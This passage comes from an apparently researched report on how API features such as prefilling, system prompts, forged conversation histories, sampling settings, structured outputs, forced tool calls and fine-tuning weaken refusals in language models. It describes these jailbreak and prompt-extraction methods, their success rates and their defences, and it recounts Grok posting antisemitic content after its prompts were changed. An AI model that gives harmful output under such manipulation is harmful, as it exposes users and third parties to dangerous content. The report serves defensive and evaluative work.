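A second large study shows more directly that the effect depends on the position of the caller's words. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families in January 2026. They placed the same misleading text either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the model's answer. The two inputs differed only in whether the text came before or after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

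The stronger form of the text, placed at the end of the user's message, raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for models answering directly and 2.8 points for models that reasoned first. The same text at the beginning of the answer raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The rate for one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Li and colleagues explain the difference by noting that safety training teaches models to scrutinize what users write. During training, models learn to continue the text after the marker, which is normally their own or an approved example.

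This agrees with the account by Qi and colleagues but adds to it. Models have learned to resist a bad suggestion in a request, but they lose much of that resistance when the same suggestion appears in their own answer.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to reconsider. In the study by Li and colleagues, it lowered the average success rate of the stronger prefill attack by 5.8 percentage points. The drop was much larger for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which responded harmfully to 35.2% of one set of requests without reasoning and to none with it. Struppek and colleagues found a similar contrast in the same model. Their any-of-many rate was 25% when the prefill was in the model's reasoning and at least 99% when the model did not reason before answering.

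This protection has limits, because an opening tailored to GPT-OSS succeeded on 92% of requests. Skipping the reasoning does make the model less capable. General-purpose openings that skipped it lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points, from a normal 96.2%. The tailored opening lowered it by only 4.8 points. Most of the harmful test requests called for facts rather than difficult reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about requests that need both.

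Some of the successes on reasoning models would also be less useful to an API customer if the service hid the reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that several models wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes, which is right for open-weight models, where the user can read everything. Li and colleagues counted them too, but also gave separate figures for nine reasoning models on one of their test sets. Under the stronger prefill attack, 26.0% of the reasoning texts and 16.6% of the final answers were harmful, and 32.5% of responses were harmful in at least one of the two. With the reasoning hidden, customers would have seen harmful content in only 16.6% of responses, roughly half of the 32.5%.

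### Commercial services in January 2026

Li and colleagues also tried their attack on commercial services. The table gives the shares of harmful responses on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Model and interface | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.58% | 93.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with a prefill | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 75.77% |
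| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |

The paper's text assigns the last pair of Gemini figures to Pro instead of Flash, but both models were clearly vulnerable. DeepSeek's text-completion interface, which fills in missing text rather than holding a conversation, returned harmful text for 40.58% of requests even without the attack, probably because safety training mostly covers requests in chat form.

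The low rates are harder to interpret. For services without a documented prefill feature, the researchers ended the conversation with an assistant message, as they did for Claude. A service may accept such a message without treating it as the start of the next answer, so the GPT results could mean either that the models resisted the attack or that the prefill never took effect. Grok's low rate came partly from a separate safety mechanism that returned errors.

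Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case, since it supported prefilling and still refused nearly everything. But Li and colleagues used one general style of attack, and Struppek and colleagues found that a model could resist some kinds of opening and fail against others. The attack's 3.46% success rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would have done against 23 styles.

### Anthropic withdraws the feature

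Anthropic seems to have regarded the problem as real. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, did not support prefilled assistant messages, and that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 returned an error for them in June. *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese edition of the launch notes, listed the removal as a breaking change and suggested alternatives but gave no reason.

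In its prompting guide, Anthropic tells developers that it removed prefill because newer models are more intelligent and follow instructions better, so most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and risks, calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The document presents the removal only as part of a change to the API, though readers may naturally infer that misuse was a motive, since the sentence about misuse directly follows the announcement of the removal.

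Anthropic may also have had a technical motive for removing prefilling. By October 2025, it already excluded prefilling when a model used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before the answer. If the caller has already begun the answer, the reasoning that should come first has no obvious place. This can't be the full explanation, because Opus 4.6 could also answer without extended thinking, and Anthropic removed prefilling in that mode too.

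The suggested replacement depends on the developer's goal. Structured outputs, which hold the answer to a set format, replace the opening brace. An instruction in the system prompt can tell the model to skip the preamble. To resume an interrupted answer, the developer puts the last part of it in a new user message and asks the model to continue. To avoid unnecessary refusals, Anthropic recommends clear requests, and it says its newer models make better decisions about when to refuse.

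Most of these replacements move the caller's words from the answer to the instructions or the request. Based on Li and colleagues' comparison, this should make the words much less useful for getting past refusals. However, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was among the current models in Anthropic's guide in November 2026, still accepts prefills. Customers can also still write complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, that model remained vulnerable to such invented histories, though less so than other models.

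In January 2026, Li and colleagues named DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Google's Gemini, alongside Claude, as services that offered prefilling, which let the caller set the start of the answer. They called the feature a significant security vulnerability and urged providers to add safeguards.

### Models that anyone can run

A provider can remove prefilling from its API but not from an open-weight model, because the user runs the software that assembles the text and can put anything after the marker that opens the model's turn. The user can also switch off any safety classifier, which leaves safety training as the main protection.

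Someone who has the weights can also bypass safety training by editing them to suppress refusals. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with models edited this way, called "abliterated" models. With five tries per request and no prefill, the abliterated models gave harmful answers to 78% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for GPT-OSS 120B. Prefilling achieved roughly the same rates on the unedited models with all 115 tries. Another model compared the quality of the answers and rated the prefilled ones better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS, but rated the abliterated models' answers better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models.

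Better resistance to prefills would give open-weight models only limited protection, because a determined user could edit the weights instead. It would help more on a commercial API, where customers can't edit the weights directly and the provider may want to keep prefilling for its ordinary uses.

Two newer defences aim for that kind of resistance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in planned stages and compares this method with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 harmful answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged method also made the models more robust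 to prefill attacks, which fits the explanation by Qi and colleagues.

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. This signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer, and it grew stronger as a harmful answer went on. The model therefore carries information about the harm while it continues to write, and a simple linear probe can detect that information and can be used to decide when to stop the answer.

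Staged training changes the weights once, so any loss of helpfulness would affect every customer, as the 2.3-point drop on AlpacaEval did for recovery training. A check in the middle of an answer can leave the weights unchanged but needs some extra computation each time it runs. Because the check has to run in the serving software, a provider can impose it on customers who use prefills, but someone running an open-weight model at home can leave it out.

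## System prompts and conversation history

When Anthropic removed prefilling, it told developers to put some of the same instructions in the system prompt. Applications need system prompts because their users won't type the instructions themselves. A recipe app has to keep the model on cooking, and a math tutor for ninth-graders has to make it give hints instead of solutions. Both examples come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Developers also use the system prompt to list the tools a model may use and to set safety rules for their product.

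None of this works if users can cancel the developer's instructions. A student could tell the tutor to forget its instructions and solve the equation. More seriously, if a model can read and forward email, a third party could send a message ordering it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The order reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions, and a model that treats all text alike may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

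### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that such attacks succeed because models often give system prompts no more priority than text from users and third parties. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and web pages and other tool results last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

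The researchers wrote two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different priority levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

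They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training. Only describing the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well. The trained model did worse on two tests of overcaution, one of which used harmless requests written to look like attacks.

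According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), much ordinary training data now consists of conversations in which the model obeyed its system prompt, so models learn to trust the system role even without special examples. The paper treats correct role labels as a security requirement, because a model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, whoever wrote it.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

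The Model Spec uses a longer ranking. The levels below are from the October 2025 version.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What takes priority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's Spec and detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's Spec, policies and added messages | Root rules |
| Developer | The API customer, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules |
| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Spec | All of the above |
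| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | Any developer or user instruction, even an implied one |
| No authority | The model's earlier answers, tool results, quoted text | Any instruction with authority |

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so a system prompt written by a customer belongs at the developer level.

Developers can set the tone, give the model a persona, limit it to one subject or stop it from recommending a competitor's products. They can even override the defaults on objectivity if they do so explicitly. They may not override root rules, which forbid detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sexual content involving minors, political persuasion aimed at particular people, and disclosure of private information. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer allows a library assistant to print any book in full,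 but the model should still decline to reproduce a copyrighted one and offer a summary. In another, a system message suspends all safety policies, and the model should still refuse a prohibited request.

Root became a separate level in September 2025. Until then, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as System. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, mention no further change to the levels.

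These levels describe how a model should behave, but its actual behavior can differ. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for reasons that don't hold in new situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure the gap between the Spec and model behavior. A root rule therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, and a developer's instructions can make the model more or less likely to follow it, as with the refusals described earlier.

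### Anyone can be the developer

The ranking assumes that developers deserve more trust than users. That is reasonable when a shop puts a chatbot on its website, but anyone with an API key can write in the developer's role. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that a model used through the API can't detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer. An attacker with a key doesn't have to overrule a developer, because the attacker can write both the developer's and the user's instructions.

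The instruction hierarchy protects an application from its users and from third-party text, but not from the person who holds the API key. It may even help that person slightly, since it trains the model to give the developer's text more weight. The model also has little way to check a system prompt's description of the application, because an impostor can copy a real hospital's description of its service word for word.

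OpenAI justifies giving developers so much freedom by arguing that developers who restrict their users too heavily will lose them to competitors. This argument covers only the interests of those users, because market pressure does not protect a third party whom a developer wants to harm. That person depends on the root rules, any safety classifiers, and the provider's monitoring of its accounts.

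### How far a system prompt shifts refusals

If a model refuses more harmful requests under a new system prompt, it may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study memory and perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are

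d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is unsafe.

The researchers kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt. They used eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and wrote each at three levels of detail. All 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favored refusing (0.302 on average) than under those that favored answering (0.553). More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for the vaguest to 0.363 for those that told the model what to do when unsure. The level of detail had no significant effect on d′, which stayed close to 2.4.

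A model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average, would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones if its c were 0.553. With a c of 0.302, it would refuse 81% and 7%. The change is real but modest, and the choice of model mattered much more. With the other factors set aside, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′ and the kind of prompt for 8%. For c, the figures were 94% and 29%.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a safety-minded system prompt, with no further training, raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and its refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. Under the formulas above, d′ increased only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater tendency to refuse.

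Neither study shows how much harm a hostile developer could do. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote their prompts to express ordinary priorities, and even those that favored answering did not tell the model to ignore safety. For cost reasons, they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for the strongest models are imprecise. The labels are also uncertain, because a small language model classified the answers, and a person who checked 105 answers from those three models agreed with it on 69%.

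Wallace and colleagues came closer to testing a hostile system prompt. According to their appendix, they put known jailbreaks in the system message, and the model trained on the hierarchy refused more often than the copy without that training. The ranking doesn't easily explain this, because the jailbreaks were in the position that the model was trained to give the highest priority. Perhaps the training made the model more likely to refuse manipulative text wherever it appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

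### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how changing a model's instructions can affect its behavior in public use. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies to people's posts on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change,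 promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and has since published Grok's system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported.

The July incident followed changes that xAI had made openly. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to encourage politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

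xAI's own explanation was more technical. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the behavior to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours. xAI later removed the old code and published the new system prompt. Czopek connects the posts with the instructions that xAI had announced, while xAI blamed the deprecated ones.

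Musk mentioned other causes. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which left it open to manipulation. Three days later, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation ...". If he was right, the same instructions might have done less damage in another model, which would agree with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that the model matters more than the prompt.

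In both cases xAI, the chatbot's operator, made or permitted the change, using the same kind of control that every API customer has over their own application. Its remedy in May was aimed at its own staff, and in July it released the update itself. xAI did not describe an outsider breaking into the system in either case.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Many companies want to keep their system prompts secret because of the work that went into them or what they contain. Wallace and colleagues note that prompts can contain business logic, safety rules and even passwords, and that knowing the prompt can help with other attacks. The reconstruction methods described earlier mostly relied on token probabilities. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested how much an outsider could recover by sending a model requests and reading its replies.

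The experiments covered 11 models and prompts from three collections. Across seven open-weight models, average recovery ranged from 43% to 74% for exact copies and from 68% to 95% for approximate ones. For one collection, the attack recovered only 14% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat, but 77% approximately. An approximate copy would probably be enough for a competitor who wanted to imitate a product.

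These models are old, and providers have since trained newer ones not to reveal their system prompts. The 63% gain in Wallace and colleagues' study was in resistance to this kind of extraction. But the researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. A system prompt must be part of the model's input to work, and anything in the input can influence the model's answers. A password in a system prompt is therefore safe only as long as the model refuses every attempt to extract it, including attempts that nobody anticipated during training. Developers are better off leaving passwords out of the prompt and using ordinary software to check permissions.

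Publishing the prompt, as xAI did, avoids this problem and lets outsiders see when the official text changes. But an update elsewhere in the software can still give the model instructions that aren't in that text, as happened in July 2025.

### Answers the model never gave

Callers who send back the whole conversation with each request can change any part of it, including the model's earlier answers. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly allows assistant messages that the model never wrote. A prefill is an assistant message that the caller writes and places last in the conversation.

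Developers have good reasons to edit the conversation history, such as shortening it to save money, correcting a mistaken answer before it causes more mistakes, or adding a few invented exchanges to show the model what format they want. An attacker can also edit the history to make it look as though the model has already agreed to something it would normally refuse.

Invented assistant messages can influence a model even though the Spec gives assistant messages no authority and OpenAI doesn't want a model's previous messages to influence how it interprets higher-level rules. An invented answer affects the next token like any other text, and the model has no memory of its own to check the conversation history against. This probably helps explain why Claude Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to invented histories.

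A provider could prevent callers from falsifying the conversation history by keeping it on its own servers and accepting only the next message. It could also let the caller store the conversation but sign each answer with a code computed from the text and a secret key, then reject any history in which a code didn't match. The signature would have to cover everything before the answer too, because otherwise it would prove only that the model had once written those words, perhaps in reply to a different question. Some APIs already tie a model's hidden reasoning to an unchanged history in a similar way.

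Both designs have drawbacks. Storing conversations means the provider keeps customers' data for longer, which some businesses don't allow. Signing avoids that, but it rules out useful edits along with harmful ones and would make it hard to move a conversation from one company's model to another's. Either design would also have to be compulsory, because attackers would otherwise keep sending histories they had written themselves.

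Even then, the caller could describe an invented conversation in the system prompt or the user's messages, but the model would at least read it as someone else's claim. Li and colleagues found misleading text much less effective in the user's message than at the start of the model's answer. Earlier answers may influence the model less than a prefill does, so protecting them may help less than this result suggests.

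## Sampling settings, output formats and forced tool calls

System prompts and invented histories change the text a model reads. Three other control features act later, when software turns the model's scores into an answer. Sampling settings change how randomly the software picks tokens, required formats rule some tokens out, and forced tool calls make the model fill in a function's arguments instead of writing an ordinary reply. All three can make a refusal less likely or impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some of them on their newest models, but not explicitly for safety.

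### Temperature and top-p

Temperature divides every logit before the softmax step. At temperature T, token i has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_V / T))

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the least likely token has a probability of 1.6% at a temperature of 0.5, 9.0% at 1 and 18.6% at 2. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

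Top-p removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. A top-p of 1 keeps every token.

The toy model from the discussion of prefilling shows how much sampling settings can matter. It starts with a refusal token 99% of the time and a compliant token 1% of the time, and after the compliant token it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. With a top-p of 0.95, only the refusal token can be sampled, so the model never complies and a safety test would find no failures. With a top-p of 1, it gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 as well makes the compliant start more likely (9.1%) and a harmful answer after it less likely (75%), so the model gives a harmful answer 6.8% of the time.

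In 2023, Huang and colleagues drew attention to the effect of sampling settings on safety training by varying the decoding settings of open-weight models. Chouldechova and colleagues later came close to the same success rate on a smaller Llama 2 model only by sampling repeatedly, so much of the original effect may not have come from unusual settings.

Newer open-weight models refuse more consistently, but temperature still affects them. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They collected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. At temperature 1, that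 range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and an answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. High temperatures also ruin text. At a temperature of 2, Llama 3.1 8B produced gibberish in 99.97% of answers with its usual top-p setting, so it needed a different method of removing unlikely tokens.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that raising the temperature made refusals less consistent without making models more compliant overall. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests received answers in more than one category. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, the highest he tested, though he suspects that this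 is because the answers were less coherent. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, so some of the variation comes from cases where the right answer is unclear.

A provider can offer high temperatures and still keep most refusals. Howard and colleagues propose first generating the opening of an answer greedily. If it looks like a refusal, the service completes and returns it. Otherwise, the service discards the opening and samples an answer at the customer's temperature. This works because refusals begin in predictable ways, as Qi and colleagues also found. The method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. However, it also preserves mistaken refusals and does not help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

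### One try and a thousand tries

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability 0.001. By the earlier formula, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A provider that tests 300 such requests once each has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 3,000 tries without a failure to be 95% confident that the average rate is below 0.001. If customers sent a million such requests, they would get about 1,000 harmful answers.

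*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that the success rate of attacks on commercial models rises fairly predictably with the number of tries. A test with one try per request misses this increase and can even rank risks in the wrong order. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

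Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the rest of the curve from a smaller test. They assume that each request has its own probability of success and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the success rate after n tries, the rate after a larger number N is approximately

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n / N)^α

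The exponent α is smaller, and the success rate climbs more slowly, when more requests have a very low probability of success. If 60% of requests succeeded within 100 tries and α were 0.4, about 84% would succeed within 1,000. In the researchers' experiments, predictions of the 1,000-try rate from 100 tries per request had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

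Forecasts far beyond the measured range are less certain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law like the one Hughes and colleagues fitted. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Even at 42%, one refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse next time.

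### Formats that leave no room to refuse

Developers often need answers that other software can read, such as a JSON record or one label from a list. Asking for the format in the prompt usually works, but not always. Many services therefore offer structured output, in which software checks the possible next tokens against the format and discards any that would break it. If S is the total probability of the tokens that remain, each token v has the new probability

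P_format(v) = P(v) / S if the format allows v, and 0 if it doesn't

This resembles a strong negative logit bias, except that the software works out which tokens to ban at every step.

If the format excludes the toy model's refusal token, S is 0.01, and the compliant token's probability rises from 1% to 100%. A prefill has the same result but controls only the opening of the answer. A format applies to the whole answer, so it can also exclude the words a model would use to start refusing later. Formats with a free-text field do less damage because the model can refuse there.

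In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), Zhang, Lu and Li sent ten models 502 requests for malicious code, with and without an output format that allows only program code. The table gives averages based on another model's judgments.

| Models | Measure | Without the format | With the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | Harmful answer | 54.9% | 81.8% |
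| Five run locally | Code that does what the request asked | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five reached through an API | Harmful answer | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five reached through an API | Code that does what the request asked | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The second measure is the better guide to practical danger, and it more than tripled on the API models. GPT-5 resisted more than most, partly because it often wrote code that did nothing, which is a kind of refusal. This is only possible if the format allows it. GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on one test set rose from 55% to 70% with a stricter format.

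A format can also dictate some of the text in the answer, which then influences later tokens much as a prefill does. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested structured-output attacks on 13 models. Their stronger attack succeeded on 94.3% to 99.5% of requests to models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It still succeeded 75.8% of the time when safety filters examined both the prompt and the format. Anthropic recommends structured outputs as a replacement for some uses of prefilling, so this finding matters for services that have removed prefills.

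### Forced tool calls

A tool call is a reply in which the model names a function, such as a web search, and supplies its arguments. The application runs the function and sends back the result. Developers normally let the model decide whether to call a tool, but many APIs also let them require a call, which is useful when a program can't handle an ordinary reply. Requiring a call also removes the ordinary reply in which the model would have refused. The model could still refuse inside a text argument, but safety training has mostly taught models to refuse in conversation.

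In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined forced calls with a misleading description of the function. Across six models, the attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of 50 harmful requests within five tries. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

| Model | Forced call | Model may choose whether to call | Same text in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
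| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

The middle column is the strongest evidence that forcing the tool call matters, because the misleading description stayed the same. But forcing isn't the only problem, since Claude and Gemini complied much more often in a tool call they could have declined (34% and 32%) than in ordinary chat.

Forcing a tool call has less effect without the misleading description. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested models on harmful tasks that required several tool calls. Forced calls lowered the refusal rates of most models that supported them, but by less than a written jailbreak did. The paper suggests that a forced call can work like a prefill, since it implies that the model has already agreed. A model can still refuse at a later step, and some did so only after running several tools.

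All these models are now old, and the studies don't show how well current ones resist forced calls.

### Keeping a way to refuse

The simplest fix is to give the format a way to refuse, such as a "cannot answer" label or an optional field for an explanation. Wu and colleagues tested a similar fix by adding a note to the function description that told the model to use the argument to decline harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell to 0% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 10% on an older GPT-4 model. This approach helps honest developers whose users might misuse an application. But an attacker with an API key writes the format and the function description, and would leave the note out unless the provider inserted it automatically.

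Models can be trained to give a safe answer that fits the required format. Zhang, Lu and Li trained three small models to refuse in words when the format allowed it, and otherwise to write harmless code unrelated to the request. With the code-only format, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 83.1% to 5.6%. Training the same model only on refusals in words lowered the rate only to 77.4%, which supports the view that ordinary refusal training doesn't carry over to code. The drawback is that if the model mistakes a legitimate request for a harmful one, the developer might receive unrelated code with no sign that it was a refusal.

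A service can report refusals outside the answer, where a required output format can't remove them. For example, when a safety classifier declines a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the API reports the refusal in the stop reason. This covers only the subjects that the classifiers screen.

Harmful text in the completed output may also be easier to recognize than an attack spread across a prompt and a format, but the screening must include tool arguments and structured fields. Wu and colleagues found that their attack never triggered Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter, which had blocked about a third of the requests in two other attacks. They also warn that an attacker could encode a harmful request so that the model can decode it but a filter can't detect it.

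### Limits on the newest models

The limits on temperature described earlier also apply to top-p. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not allow custom values for either setting. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove both settings for the other models in the family unless reasoning is off. Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (which restricts sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens), according to OpenRouter (2026).

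Anthropic also ended forced tool use on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A request that forces a tool call now returns an error, though developers can still turn tools off or let the model choose whether to call one. To get a call, they can say in the prompt when the tool applies. They can also use structured outputs, or an option that checks tool arguments against a format, to get valid data.

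Safety may have contributed to these limits, but neither company's documents give it as a reason. Always-on reasoning is a plausible technical explanation. Like a prefill, a required tool call leaves no obvious place for reasoning before the answer, and Opus 5.5 lost forced tool use in the same release that made reasoning compulsory. High temperatures could also derail a long chain of reasoning. This would explain why OpenAI allows custom temperatures only when reasoning is off, a rule the company would have little reason to adopt if it were worried mainly about refusals. Both companies also still offer structured output, which can remove refusals in much the same way as a forced call.

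Fixed sampling settings prevent customers from making unlikely answers more likely. Customers can still sample repeatedly, however, because a model at its default settings can give different answers to the same request.

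## How fine-tuning weakens refusals

A fine-tuning endpoint lets customers change the model's weights, unlike sampling settings, output formats and forced tool calls. These changes can undo some of the safety training for every later request to the fine-tuned model. In 2023, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Harmless training data can also reduce refusals, and training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations.

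### From uploaded examples to a private model

To fine-tune a model, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of example conversations, each ending with the answer the model should give, and picks a base model. The file must contain at least 10 examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50. OpenAI trains a copy of the base model on its own servers, which takes minutes or hours, and sends back a name for the copy. The customer uses this name in ordinary API requests and never receives the weights. OpenAI is now winding the service down.

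Let sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ be the system prompt, user message and desired answer in example i, θ the weights of the original model, and Δ the change that training makes to them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the Δ that minimizes a sum over all m examples:

L(Δ) = −ln P(a₁ | s₁, u₁; θ + Δ) − … − ln P(a_m | s_m, u_m; θ + Δ)

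An example adds 4.6 to the training loss if the model gives the desired answer a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training reduces this loss by making the customer's answers more likely, with the strongest push on answers the model would rarely have given by itself.

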